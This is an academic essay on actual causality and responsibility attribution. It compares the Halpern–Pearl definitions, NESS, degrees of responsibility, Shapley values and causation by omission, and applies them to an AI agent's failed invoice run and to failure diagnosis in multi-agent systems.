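In the second coffee story, the assassin acted on what he saw, so if we freeze his action, he still takes it in a world where he has no reason to. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that this problem arises regularly when agents act in sequence, and that adding a condition about normality doesn't always help.

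The process in their title is a standard model of several agents who act step by step, each seeing only part of the situation. At each step, an agent's choice depends on its information state, which can include its observations and earlier actions. They turn the process into a structural model by treating all chance events as fixed inputs. If we change an action and keep the chance events the same, the model's equations give exactly one alternative run.

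In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and his policy is to poison it unless he already has. He poisons it at the first chance but not the second, and the victim dies. To save the victim, we would have to stop the first poisoning and also keep the assassin from poisoning the water at the second chance. The smallest but-for cause is therefore the pair of facts that he poisoned the water the first time and did not poison it the second time. It seems absurd to count the second fact as part of the cause of death. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second action fixed at "no poison", so only the first counts as the cause.

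They use this story to introduce a property they call counterfactual eligibility. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent's information state at that step is the same in the actual run and in the alternative run that shows the dependence. At his second chance, the assassin faced poisoned water in the actual run but would face clean water in the alternative run, so his second action can be a contingency but not part of the cause.

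In the second story, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine, and he chooses the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. All three Halpern–Pearl definitions count the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives. But the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine, so the bodyguard had no control over the result. Adding normality doesn't fix this either. Given what the assassin wanted, a world where the poison and antidote end up in the same drink is less normal than the actual one, so the normality condition excludes it. The death then has no cause, because even the assassin's act no longer counts as one.

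Their second property is that the cause and the contingency, taken together, must be minimal. The bodyguard's choice counts as a cause only under the contingency that the poison is in the wine. But the assassin's act is a cause without any contingency, since the victim lives if the poison goes in the water. The Halpern–Pearl definitions require only the cause to be minimal, so they also allow the larger combination of the bodyguard's choice and the contingency.

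Triantafyllou and colleagues give a definition with both properties. It starts from a but-for cause, which is a minimal set of actions whose change would alter the outcome. An action in the set is part of the cause if its agent would still have the same information when the set is changed. Otherwise it is part of the contingency. In the first story the first poisoning is the cause, and in the second only the assassin's act is.

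Much of the disagreement with Halpern is about what counts as sticking to what actually happened. Halpern allows us to hold fixed the fact that the poison is in the wine, because the assassin did put it there. Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that he put it there only because the antidote was in the water, and that the conditions for an action are as much a part of what happened as the action.

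### The card game

To see how often this matters, they tested the definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel. Four players, in two teams of two, each hold cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round, the players see a prize card and each play one card. The team with the higher total wins the prize, and the played cards leave the game. The team with the most points after N rounds wins.

In this game, an action may be unavailable in the alternative run, not just unmotivated. In one five-round example, the prizes appear in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and every player plays the card that matches each prize, so all rounds are ties and the game ends 0–0. Suppose one player had played the 1 in the second round instead of the 4. That player could not then play the 1 in the last round, because it would already have been used. The choices in between would also change. In the third round, the player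 actually held the cards 1, 2 and 3, but in the alternative run would hold 2, 3 and 4. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition nevertheless counts the card played in the third round as part of one of the causes of the draw.

For each N from 4 to 8, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 50 games that the team under study failed to win, and searched for every combination of up to four actions that would have changed the result. The team takes 12 actions in a game with N = 6. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more of these actions as parts of causes when the player's information had changed, and the but-for test counted three or more. The Halpern–Pearl definition also typically produced at least 13 causes per game, of which four or more failed the second property.

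They then corrected these violations and recalculated each player's degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1 that is lower when reversing the outcome takes more changes. The largest combined change in the two team members' responsibility in any game ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how responsibility was calculated. With the best-known method, correcting violations of the second property made a difference in only one of the 250 games, but correcting violations of the first could change the result a great deal.

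The experiment shows that the definitions often disagree in a game with simple players. It doesn't show which definition is right, because Triantafyllou and colleagues counted violations of properties that they had proposed themselves. They also knew the players' policies and all the chance events, which an investigator usually doesn't know.

Their definition also has a drawback. It allows only actions as contingencies, so we can't hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed. If he and Suzy throw at the same moment, neither has information about the other's throw. The bottle survives only if both throws change, so the definition counts the two throws together as the cause, even though Billy's rock missed. The definition handles reactions better than the modified Halpern–Pearl definition does, but in this form it loses the original solution to preemption.

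It also has an odd effect on an AI agent that rereads its whole record before every step. Changing one step changes the agent's information at every later step, so no later action can be part of the same cause. In the original invoice run, the wrong address is then a cause, with the right total as its contingency, and the wrong total is never part of a cause. If the agent instead worked out the total from the order alone, the address would not affect its information at step 2, and the two errors would be a cause together. The verdict therefore depends on how much of the record we think the agent actually used.

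### Who chooses the variables?

In the rock-throwing example, none of the definitions could distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's until the model included a variable for Billy's miss. Modellers may not always have such a good reason to add a variable.

Halpern gives an example in which a forest burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. In the simple model, under the modified definition, the two together are the cause. We can add a variable for "match but no lightning" and have the fire happen if there is lightning or if this variable is 1. The fire still happens in exactly the same circumstances. But the new variable is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0, the fire depends on the lightning. Under all three versions of the definition, the lightning is now a cause by itself and the match isn't part of any cause.

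Anyone can do the same to the original invoice run. Let T be 1 if only the total is wrong, and replace the equation for the failure with

T = E2 and not-E1

F = S and not-R and (E1 or T)

This gives the same F as before for every combination of steps. But with T frozen at 0, the failure depends on the address, so the wrong address alone is a cause and the wrong total is not. If we instead add a variable for "only the address is wrong", the wrong total alone is a cause and the wrong address is not.

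Halpern considers this a feature. Someone who includes such a variable cares how the outcome came about, and in this model cares only whether it came about through the lightning. That describes the modeller fairly, but it gives the developer who worked on the part of the system that got the address wrong little reason to accept the result. T does seem different from the bounced invoice. A dispute by the client is a separate event that someone could observe or prevent, whereas T just restates the two errors in a way that favours one of them. Requiring every variable to represent a separate event would exclude T, though people could still argue about which events to include.

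Under the older definitions, whether something counts as a cause also depends on which values the variables can take. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river and company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. B is not a cause if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, but it becomes one under the original and updated definitions if A could also have dumped, say, 30 kilograms. The modified definition doesn't consider other amounts for A when testing B, so it counts only A as a cause.

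When chance plays a role, the modeller must also choose among structural models. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several models can give the same probabilities for everything that might happen but disagree about what would have happened in a particular run. They use a type of model that excludes one kind of odd answer, in which changing an action switches the next situation to a different one without making that one more likely relative to the one that occurred. They acknowledge that the choice of model can greatly affect claims about causes.

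A more basic objection is that often nobody can write the model. Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, give the example of losing a point in an Atari game. The game has nearly 30,000 variables at each time step, so even a short game has tens of millions, and a player can't set them directly. They propose a definition that doesn't need a causal graph. An event is a cause only if it raises the minimum probability of the outcome over everything the agent might do afterwards, and nothing later cancels the rise. The variables that changed in the event must also have contributed to the rise. Reinforcement learning can learn the minimum from data.

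This avoids writing equations, but it also changes the answer. In the original invoice run, the agent could still have run the review after both errors, and it could still have held the invoice back after skipping the review. The minimum probability that a wrong invoice goes out therefore stays at 0 until the agent sends it, then rises to 1, so only the sending can be a cause. If the failure is instead defined as no correct invoice going out, the minimum rises to 1 when the agent skips the review, so skipping the review is the cause. Fatemi and Gowda's definition picks out the step after which the agent can no longer avoid the failure, and it doesn't count earlier mistakes that the agent could still have recovered from.

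### The cost of finding a contingency

Even with a good model, someone has to find a contingency that works or show that there is none. Under the modified definition, every other variable can be frozen or not, so with 30 other variables there are about a billion possible sets of variables to freeze.

Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed contingency, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Deciding causation under the original definition is harder. That definition allows imagined values, and checking part (b) for each proposed contingency means going through all the ways of putting other variables back to their actual values. The modified definition requires only the search for a contingency, and Halpern counts this among its main advantages. If the candidate cause consists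 of several events, however, AC3 also requires showing that no smaller group of them would do.

Researchers have responded mostly by giving up exact answers. Urbaniak and colleagues consider exact methods usable only for toy-sized models. They draw many contingencies at random, instead of searching for one that reveals a dependence, and calculate how strongly the outcome depends on the event on average. Each event gets a score rather than a yes or no, and they prove that under certain conditions the score is above zero exactly when the event is an actual cause. Sampling may miss a contingency that reveals a dependence if it is rare, and in the worst case, finding it this way takes as much computation as a full search. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate alternative runs.

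Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, keep the search exact but make the model smaller. They study systems that move between states with known probabilities, and use a version of the definition in which a cause must make the outcome more probable. They first group similar states into a simpler model and search it for a cause with an automated solver. Any cause they find there is also a cause in the full model. If they find none, they add detail to the model and search again. The method improved efficiency by up to 95%, and they applied it to failures of a simulated car, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot.

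*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses the 2022 definition to search for causes in sequences of decisions with a fixed amount of computation. The search program explores combinations of changed actions as a tree and spends more time on the promising branches. In three card games, it almost always came closer to the exact degrees of responsibility than random or exhaustive search with the same amount of computation.

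To work out what would have happened after a different action, Triantafyllou and Radanovic need to know the chance events behind the actual run. Often they can only guess these from the record, so they average over many possible versions. If the record has too little information to show which version is right, the result may be far from correct even with unlimited computing time. An investigator has the same problem when an agent's log shows its actions but not the random draws behind them.

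## What if several mistakes would each have ruined the run?

In the original invoice run, either error alone would have spoiled the invoice. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several events occur and each is enough for the outcome given the rest of the situation. It differs from preemption because neither error stopped the other from having its effect. Neither error is at fault under the but-for test. Each is a cause under the original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions, but under the modified definition only the two errors together are a cause.

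Such cases become more common as runs get longer. Suppose an agent fills in a form with ten entries, each with an independent 0.05 probability of being wrong, and nobody checks the form. At least one entry is wrong in 40% of the forms, and 21% of those spoiled forms contain two or more wrong entries. With fifty entries, 78% of the spoiled forms contain two or more. No wrong entry would then be at fault under the but-for test in most of the failed runs.

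### Causes and parts of causes

Lightning and an arsonist's match start a forest fire together. Either might have been enough alone, or the fire might have needed both. Under the older Halpern–Pearl definitions, the lightning and the match are each a cause in both situations. Under the modified definition, each is a cause if the fire needed both, but if either was enough, only the two together are a cause, and each is part of that cause. Halpern sees an argument for each approach, since the older definitions count the lightning as a cause outright, while the modified one distinguishes the two situations.

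The difference matters to someone repairing the agent. For the invoice run, the modified definition gives three causes: the two errors together, the skipped review, and the sending. Undoing any one of these would have prevented the failure. The older definitions list four single steps, and a developer can't tell from that list that correcting one of the errors won't help unless the other is corrected too.

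It could also matter in court. In the polluted river example, company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60. If 50 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, the two companies together are a cause under the modified definition, but neither is a cause alone. If the law held companies liable only for harm they caused, neither would be liable unless the law also covered parts of causes. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his definition, so the natural reading of such a law would include the parts.

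Working with parts of causes is less convenient when there are many of them. If a candidate wins all 11 votes, each of the 11 voters is a cause of the win under the older definitions. Under the modified definition, each of the 462 possible groups of six voters is a cause, because the candidate would have lost if those six had voted the other way.

Adding a variable for "only the total is wrong" made the wrong address a cause by itself and excluded the wrong total. Halpern also considers adding three variables to the forest fire example, for lightning alone, the match alone, and both together. With the corresponding variables for the invoice, each error becomes a cause by itself, because we can freeze the two single-error variables at 0 and then correct either error. That would be reasonable if the client forgave single errors but complained about invoices with two. If nobody treats invoices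 with one error differently from invoices with two, the extra variables have no purpose, and the pair of errors is the better answer.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The standard legal example of overdetermination is a house that burns down when two separate fires reach it together, each large enough to destroy it. The but-for test clears both people who started the fires. In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that doesn't, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. He called it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes Wright's wording, in which a cause is "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". The whole set must be enough to produce the outcome.

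For the invoice there are two such sets:

- wrong address, skipped review, sending
- wrong total, skipped review, sending

Everything in both sets happened, and each set is enough for a wrong invoice to go out. If we take any element out of either set, the rest is not enough. All four steps are therefore NESS causes.

The test gets this result because the first set leaves out the total. The error in the address is therefore necessary for that set to be sufficient, even though the total was also wrong. Wright calls this weak necessity, because the step only has to be necessary for one sufficient set, even if other sufficient sets exist. The but-for test requires strong necessity, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the step.

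Wright (2023), in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, reports that courts increasingly accept and use the NESS analysis, including the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. But Wright is the test's own author, and the but-for test remains dominant in practice. The legal theorist Michael Moore rejects NESS, along with any other account that explains a particular case of causation through general laws, and thinks that we simply recognize causation when we see it. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, answers that Moore relies too much on his own intuition. Recognition would also do little to settle a disagreement between developers who see different causes in the same log.

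### What makes a set sufficient?

The main objection to NESS is that it lacks a clear definition of "sufficient." Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, finds the test simple and intuitive but considers this a serious problem. Logical sufficiency doesn't work as a definition. If the post office returns only invoices with wrong addresses, a return is sufficient to infer that the address was wrong, but it didn't cause the error.

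Wright's answer is that the set must be causally sufficient. Its members must make up the whole "if" part of a causal law, and the outcome must be the "then" part. Such laws run in one direction only, from the wrong address to the return. Wright is skeptical of structural equations, but Beckers points out that they do just what Wright asks for, since each equation also runs in one direction. He therefore uses them to state the test exactly:

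- A group of facts is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation produces it given those facts, whatever values the other variables take.
- A fact C is a direct NESS cause if there is a group W of actual facts such that C and W together are sufficient but W alone is not.
- C is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from C to the outcome.

The exact version still depends on how we describe the facts. Suppose it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish in the river. Company A's 100 kilograms are enough without company B's 60, and B's 60 are not enough alone. If the only fact we use about A is that it dumped 100 kilograms, B is not a NESS cause. But A also dumped at least 20 kilograms. That fact and B's 60 kilograms are together sufficient, and B's share is necessary for that, so B becomes a cause. Halpern says B would typically count as a contributing cause in law, which favours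 the second description, although the test itself doesn't require that description.

### How NESS and Halpern–Pearl come apart

Every but-for cause is a cause under both Beckers' version of NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definitions. When the but-for test fails, the original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions test for dependence in hypothetical circumstances, whereas NESS uses only some of the actual facts.

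The definitions disagree in an abstract example from Beckers, which we can illustrate with an invoice. Suppose the agent has written a wrong total in its notes. It could fill in the invoice from these notes, but it copies last month's invoice instead, which also gives a wrong total. Under the updated Halpern–Pearl definition, the mistake in the notes is a cause of the wrong invoice, because if the agent had used its notes, only that mistake would have made the invoice wrong. Under the modified definition, the mistake is part of a cause, together with the agent's decision not to use the notes. NESS excludes the mistake, since copying last month's invoice was enough and no sufficient set of actual facts needs the notes. NESS seems right here, because the agent never used the notes, so the mistake in them doesn't explain this invoice.

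Halpern had earlier built a definition from the NESS idea. It allows only single events as causes, and it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition on all the examples in Halpern and Pearl's paper. Beckers argues that it isn't a faithful version of NESS, because it misses some but-for causes. In his example, a supervisor shoots a victim only because her trainee loses his nerve and doesn't fire. The victim would have lived if the supervisor hadn't fired, but Halpern's definition doesn't count her shot as a cause.

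NESS also has trouble with chains of causes. In the earlier example, the invoice bounced because of its address. If the address is right and only the total is wrong, the invoice arrives, the client disputes the total, and the company gets the invoice back unpaid. Because the address is right, the invoice doesn't bounce. Because it doesn't bounce and the total is wrong, the client disputes it. Each link is a direct NESS cause of the next, so the right address counts as a cause of the failure. Beckers finds the same fault in the rock-throwing example. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, Suzy's not throwing counts as a cause under NESS, which he calls unacceptable.

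His counterfactual NESS definition rules out a NESS cause if every alternative to it would have led to the same outcome through only variables on the actual route. The right address led to the failure through two variables, the bounce (which didn't happen) and the dispute (which did). A wrong address would have led to the failure through the bounce alone, which is already on the actual route, so the right address no longer counts as a cause.

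In the run where the invoice did bounce, the wrong address led to the failure through the bounce. The right address would have led to the failure only with the dispute as well, which is not on that route, so the wrong address still counts as a cause. An earlier, stricter definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens required that the alternative not lead to the outcome by any route. It wrongly implied that Suzy's throw was not a cause in the original example, because Billy's rock would have hit if she hadn't thrown.

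In the original invoice run, the right address would not have contributed to the failure by any route, and the same goes for the alternatives to the other three steps. The counterfactual version therefore agrees with plain NESS:

| Step | But-for test | Original and updated Halpern–Pearl | Modified Halpern–Pearl | NESS, plain or counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong address | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause, with step 2 | Cause |
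| 2: wrong total | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause, with step 1 | Cause |
| 3: review skipped | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| 4: invoice sent | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

### Finding a set of repairs

Overdetermination can mislead a developer who tests one repair at a time. Suppose she corrects how the agent looks up addresses and reruns it with the other steps as recorded. The invoice is still wrong, so she concludes that the address wasn't the problem and undoes the repair. She then does the same with the total, and so discards two good repairs. An automated search for one decisive step misses both errors in the same way when it keeps later steps as recorded.

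Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, a method for diagnosing failed runs of AI agents, define the target as a set of steps. They consider only active steps, in which an agent makes a decision of its own, and ignore steps that just pass information on. In slightly simplified notation, they look for

S* = a smallest set S of active steps such that correcting the steps in S yields the expected output.

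Earlier steps stay as recorded, and later steps may adapt to the corrections. If the company has no review and the expected output is a correct invoice, the answer is steps 1 and 2 together, as long as a step adapts only to changes it depends on. Under Xia and colleagues' definition, which tests one correction at a time, no step is decisive in such a case if the agent always miscalculates this client's total.

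The pair of errors is also a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, but a cause under that definition must have no unnecessary members, whereas S* must have as few members as possible. When a review is available and we count skipping it (step 3) as an active step, running the review is one correction and repairing both errors takes two. S* is then step 3 alone, which again leaves out the errors. Under the modified definition, the skipped review and the pair of errors are each a cause. A developer may prefer to have both options, since a review takes time on every invoice and correcting the address lookup may not.

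The definitions also differ because S* has to work as a repair. In the case of the bounced invoice at a company with no review, the modified definition counts only the wrong address as a cause, since we can freeze the fact that the client never disputed anything. But if we correct only the address, the invoice arrives, the client disputes the total, and the run still fails. S* therefore includes the wrong total, which had no effect on the actual run. Since a repair set can contain mistakes that weren't causes, we shouldn't use it to explain what went wrong.

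The method Rafi and colleagues run is narrower than their definition. A language model lists suspicious steps, labels how they depend on one another, and keeps at most three. It judges whether correcting each step alone would recover the expected output, and picks the earliest one that passes. With no review, neither invoice error would pass this test. In a final check, the model sorts nearby steps into root causes, steps that pass an error on, symptoms, and contributing steps that aren't enough to cause the failure alone. The invoice errors fit none of these categories well. Each was enough to cause the failure, so neither is a contributing step. But correcting a root cause should save the run, and correcting either error alone doesn't.

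On Who&When, FALAT's best configurations picked the labelled step in 46.0% of runs from automatically built systems and 29.1% of runs from hand-built systems. Who&When labels only one step per run, so these figures don't measure how well the method would find pairs of mistakes. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge interacting errors as a limitation.

Testing all the pairs soon takes a lot of reruns. A run of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If the developer already has a list of suspected mistakes, she can use fewer reruns. She can correct all the mistakes at once, check that the run now succeeds, and then put them back one at a time, leaving each one in only if the run still succeeds. With three mistakes this takes four reruns, as long as the agent behaves the same way each time.

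However, the answer depends on the order. If she first puts back the mistake of skipping the review, the invoice is still correct, but she then needs both other corrections. If she first puts back the wrong address and the wrong total, the review catches both, so she needs only the review. Either set of corrections is a valid repair, but one pass finds only one of them.

### Dividing responsibility

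Instead of asking only whether a step is a cause, we can ask how much responsibility it carries. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on it. Something that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner has degree 1, because the result already depends on it. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote matters, so each vote has degree 1/6.

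In the invoice run, the failure depends on the address only after we make one change, correcting the total. The wrong address therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and so does the wrong total. The skipped review and the sending each have degree 1. The older Halpern–Pearl definitions call all four steps causes without making this distinction. Halpern therefore uses responsibility to distinguish fires that needed both lightning and a match from fires where either was enough.

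Freezing a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change, so in the bounced run we can freeze the absence of a dispute, and the wrong address has degree 1. Chockler and Halpern also consider excluding unreasonable contingencies, such as one where a perfectly aimed rock misses. If we likewise exclude the case where a client receives a wrong total and doesn't dispute it, we have to correct the total instead. That counts as a change, so the wrong address has degree 1/2.

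The degrees of responsibility in the invoice run add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern suggest using such degrees to measure fault tolerance. If any one of three states is enough for a system to meet its specification, each state has degree 1/3, and the system can survive the loss of any two.

When several agents work on a task, someone has to decide how to combine each agent's steps into a degree of responsibility. Triantafyllou and Radanovic divide the number of the agent's actions in a cause by the total number of actions we must change, including those in the contingency. The agent's degree is the highest result over all causes. If one agent prepares the draft invoice, working out the total from the order alone, and another reviews and sends it, the first agent made both errors and has degree 2/2 = 1. If two agents had split the draft without seeing each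 other's work, each would have degree 1/2. A company could therefore halve each agent's responsibility by dividing up the work, even though the same two mistakes would reach the client.

### The Shapley value of each step

Shares that add up require a different method. Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953 for dividing what a group gains by cooperating. We add the members one at a time, record how much each one changes the result, and average each member's changes over every possible order.

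To apply this to the invoice, we start by letting the agent choose every step as it usually would, which gives a 0.2 probability of a wrong invoice. We then fix the steps at their recorded values, one after another, and note how much the probability of failure rises each time. Once all the steps are fixed, the probability is 1.

If we hold the wrong address first, the probability of failure rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because only a review can now prevent the failure. Holding the wrong total next changes nothing. Holding the skipped review then raises the probability from 0.5 to 1. If we begin with the skipped review instead, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which is the chance of at least one error. The first error we hold after that raises it from 0.4 to 1. The table leaves out sending because the agent always sends, so holding it adds nothing at any point in the order.

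| Order in which we hold the steps | Wrong address | Wrong total | Skipped review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, total, review | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Address, review, total | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total, address, review | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total, review, address | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Review, address, total | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Review, total, address | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are therefore 0.2 for the wrong address, 0.2 for the wrong total, 0.4 for the skipped review and 0 for the sending. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the agent's usual failure rate of 0.2 and the certain failure of this run. The first row matches how much the chance of avoiding failure fell at each step of the run, so the wrong total gets nothing there because it came second. Averaging over all the orders treats the two errors alike. We can calculate the values exactly because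 we know the agent's habits. A developer who didn't know them would have to estimate the values by rerunning the agent many times.

### Why sending gets either everything or nothing

Sending has the highest possible degree of responsibility but a Shapley value of 0. The results differ mainly because the methods use different baselines, rather than because one averages and the other counts changes. Chockler and Halpern compare sending the invoice with not sending it, whereas our Shapley calculation compares it with what the agent usually does, which is also to send it. If the agent held back one invoice in ten, sending would have a Shapley value of 0.0625.

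We can check this by keeping Shapley's method and changing the comparison. One option is to set every step we aren't holding fixed to its correct value: the right address, the right total, a review, and an invoice that goes out. Another is to set those steps to the opposite of their recorded values, which differs from the first option only in that the agent doesn't send the invoice.

| Step | Degree of responsibility | Shapley, compared with habits | Shapley, compared with correct conduct | Shapley, compared with the opposite |
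|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong address | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 2: wrong total | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 3: review skipped | 1 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4: invoice sent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Sum | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

When we compare each step with its opposite, sending the invoice gets the same share as skipping the review, as it does under Chockler and Halpern's measure. It gets no share when we compare each step with correct conduct, because sending it was the agent's job.

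Comparing an agent's actions with its habits excuses whatever it always does wrong. If this agent never ran the review, the review's share would fall from 0.4 to 0, and each error would get 0.3. The developer would see no reason to add a review, even though it would prevent all of these failures. Comparing the actions with correct conduct avoids this problem, but someone has to specify the correct conduct at every step.

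Courts have also divided liability according to what usually happens. Wright and Puppe (2016) mention a 1989 New York case about the drug DES, in which the court made manufacturers liable in proportion to their market shares. A manufacturer couldn't escape liability by proving that it hadn't caused a particular plaintiff's injury, because the court held that this would upset the proportions. Wright and Puppe call the scheme second best. The shares reflect how much of the drug each company sold in general, so a court can't use them to determine who caused a particular injury.

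### Do people divide responsibility this way?

Psychologists have compared Chockler and Halpern's measure with the responsibility that people assign to members of a group. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which players had to count triangles. A version of the measure predicted people's judgments better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's own count was. People therefore seem to consider what the rest of the group did, and not just whether one player made the difference or how badly that player performed. But many other measures, including the Shapley value, also give a member less responsibility when others would have produced the same result, so beating these two models doesn't show that people follow 1/(k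 + 1) in particular. The experiment also concerned responsibility shared among several people, whereas in the invoice example a single agent makes both errors.

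## Can a step that was never taken be the cause?

The skipped review at step 3 ranked at least as high as any other step on every measure in the previous section, even though the agent did nothing at that step. An action that nobody took, considered as a possible cause, is called an omission. Counterfactual tests have no special rule for omissions, so they treat R like any other variable.

However, plenty of other people also failed to review the invoice. The user who asked for it could have checked it before it went out, the client could have asked to see a draft, and even a stranger in another city would have caught the errors if she had somehow read it in time. Let U, C and B be 1 if the user, the client and the stranger review the invoice before the agent sends it:

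F = S and not-R and not-U and not-C and not-B and (E1 or E2)

None of the four reviews took place in the recorded run, and any one of them would have prevented the failure, so the stranger's omission is a but-for cause. It is also a cause under NESS and all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. Its degree of responsibility is 1, compared with 1/2 for the wrong address. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, call this the problem of profligate causes, a name from the philosopher Peter Menzies.

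Shares of responsibility have the same problem. When we compared each step with its opposite, the skipped review had a Shapley value of 5/12. If we add a hundred strangers to the model, its value falls to just under 1%, and each stranger's is also just under 1%. The problem disappears if we compare what everyone did with what they should have done, because strangers aren't supposed to review the company's invoices. The skipped review then keeps its 2/3 and the strangers get nothing. But that comparison relies on a norm about who should review what, which the equations don't contain.

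The problem did not arise in the original model because it had no variables for anyone else's review. Leaving them out was sensible, but we still need to justify it.

### None of them or all of them

Some philosophers deny that omissions are ever causes. One argument is that only events can be causes and an omission isn't an event. Another is that a cause must be physically connected to its effect, for example by passing energy to it, and a review that never happened passes nothing to an invoice.

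Phil Dowe, who holds a physical theory of this kind, offers a substitute he calls quasi-causation. Roughly, an omission quasi-causes an outcome if something else really caused the outcome and the missing action would have prevented it by interacting with that cause. A review would have corrected the draft before the agent sent it, so skipping the review is a quasi-cause of the failure. But the stranger's review would have corrected it too, so her omission is also a quasi-cause.

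Helen Beebee argues that omissions can explain an outcome without causing it. When we are told that the agent skipped the review, we learn something about the invoice's history, namely that no review corrected it. On her view, people call the omission a cause because they confuse causes with explanations. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, objects that we learn the same kind of thing about the invoice's history from the stranger's omission. If people were confusing causes with explanations, they would call the stranger's omission a cause too, but they don't.

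David Lewis, by contrast, thought that dependence was enough to make all these omissions causes, and that context determines which ones are worth mentioning. If there is causation by omission at all, he wrote, there is "far more of it than we would normally want to mention". A developer who asks why a wrong invoice went out already knows that strangers don't review the company's invoices, so telling her that would be accurate but useless.

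McGrath replies that when people are asked whether the stranger's omission was a cause, they say no, and they believe it. Lewis's account explains why people would leave a useless truth unmentioned, but not why they would believe it was false. Pointing out that the stranger could have prevented the failure doesn't usually change their minds. They are more likely to conclude that dependence isn't enough for causation.

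### Only omissions that break a norm

In McGrath's example, a plant dies while its owner, Alice, is away. Barry had promised to water it and didn't. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of the plant, didn't water it either. Barry's omission seems to be a cause of the plant's death and Carlos's doesn't, although the plant would have lived if either had watered it.

She considers several ways to separate omissions that are causes from those that aren't. One test counts an omission as a cause only if the missing action was the likeliest way for someone to prevent the outcome. This seems too narrow. Suppose Larry promises to water a plant, then lets it die because he enjoys watching plants die. The person most likely to have saved it was a neighbour who nearly walked past the window, yet Larry's omission still seems to be a cause. A test based on moral duty is also too narrow, since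 an alarm clock that doesn't ring can make someone late and clocks have no duties. A test based on what it was reasonable to expect is too broad. Larry could plant false evidence that Iris will water the plant, which would make it reasonable to expect her to do so but wouldn't make her omission a cause.

McGrath settles on what is normal, in the sense of what is supposed to happen. In the version she published in 2005, an omission causes an event if

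- the omission and the event both occurred, and
- the missing action is a normal would-be preventer of the event.

A would-be preventer is an action that would have prevented the event. It is normal if it was supposed to prevent the event by some standard that applies to the situation. The standard could come from a promise, the purpose of a device, the function of an organ, or a habit. For example, if Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant and forgets one week, his habit is enough to make the omission a cause of the plant's death.

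The invoice agent's instructions required a review, so skipping it was a cause. The stranger's omission wasn't, because no standard required her to look at the invoice. The user's omission was a cause only if the company expects users to check what the agent drafts. Violating one standard is enough, so the agent's omission would still be a cause if it had never run a review before, even though skipping the review would then be normal for the agent.

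Because any one standard is enough, the definition can easily become too broad. If the company's handbook makes every employee responsible for quality, each employee's failure to check the invoice might count as a cause.

The main objection to McGrath's view is that causation is a natural relation, like gravity, and shouldn't depend on promises or instructions. Suppose two agents take the same actions and send the same wrong invoice, but only the first had been instructed to review invoices, and it ignored the instruction. On that view, the missing review caused the failure only in the first agent's run (assuming no other standard applies), even though the instruction had no effect on what happened.

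McGrath replies that standards don't have to come from people. Even in a world without people, plants could die because the usual April rain didn't come. She also argues that nature has norms, since hearts are supposed to pump blood, so the natural and the normative may be less opposed than the objection assumes. Even if the critics are right, she adds, her definition still describes when people are willing to call an omission a cause.

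The reply about nature doesn't help much with the invoice, where the norm is a one-line instruction in a file. But the objection is less serious if we separate whether a review would have prevented the failure from whether we call the missing review a cause. In both runs a review would have prevented the failure, regardless of the instruction. The instruction affects only the second question.

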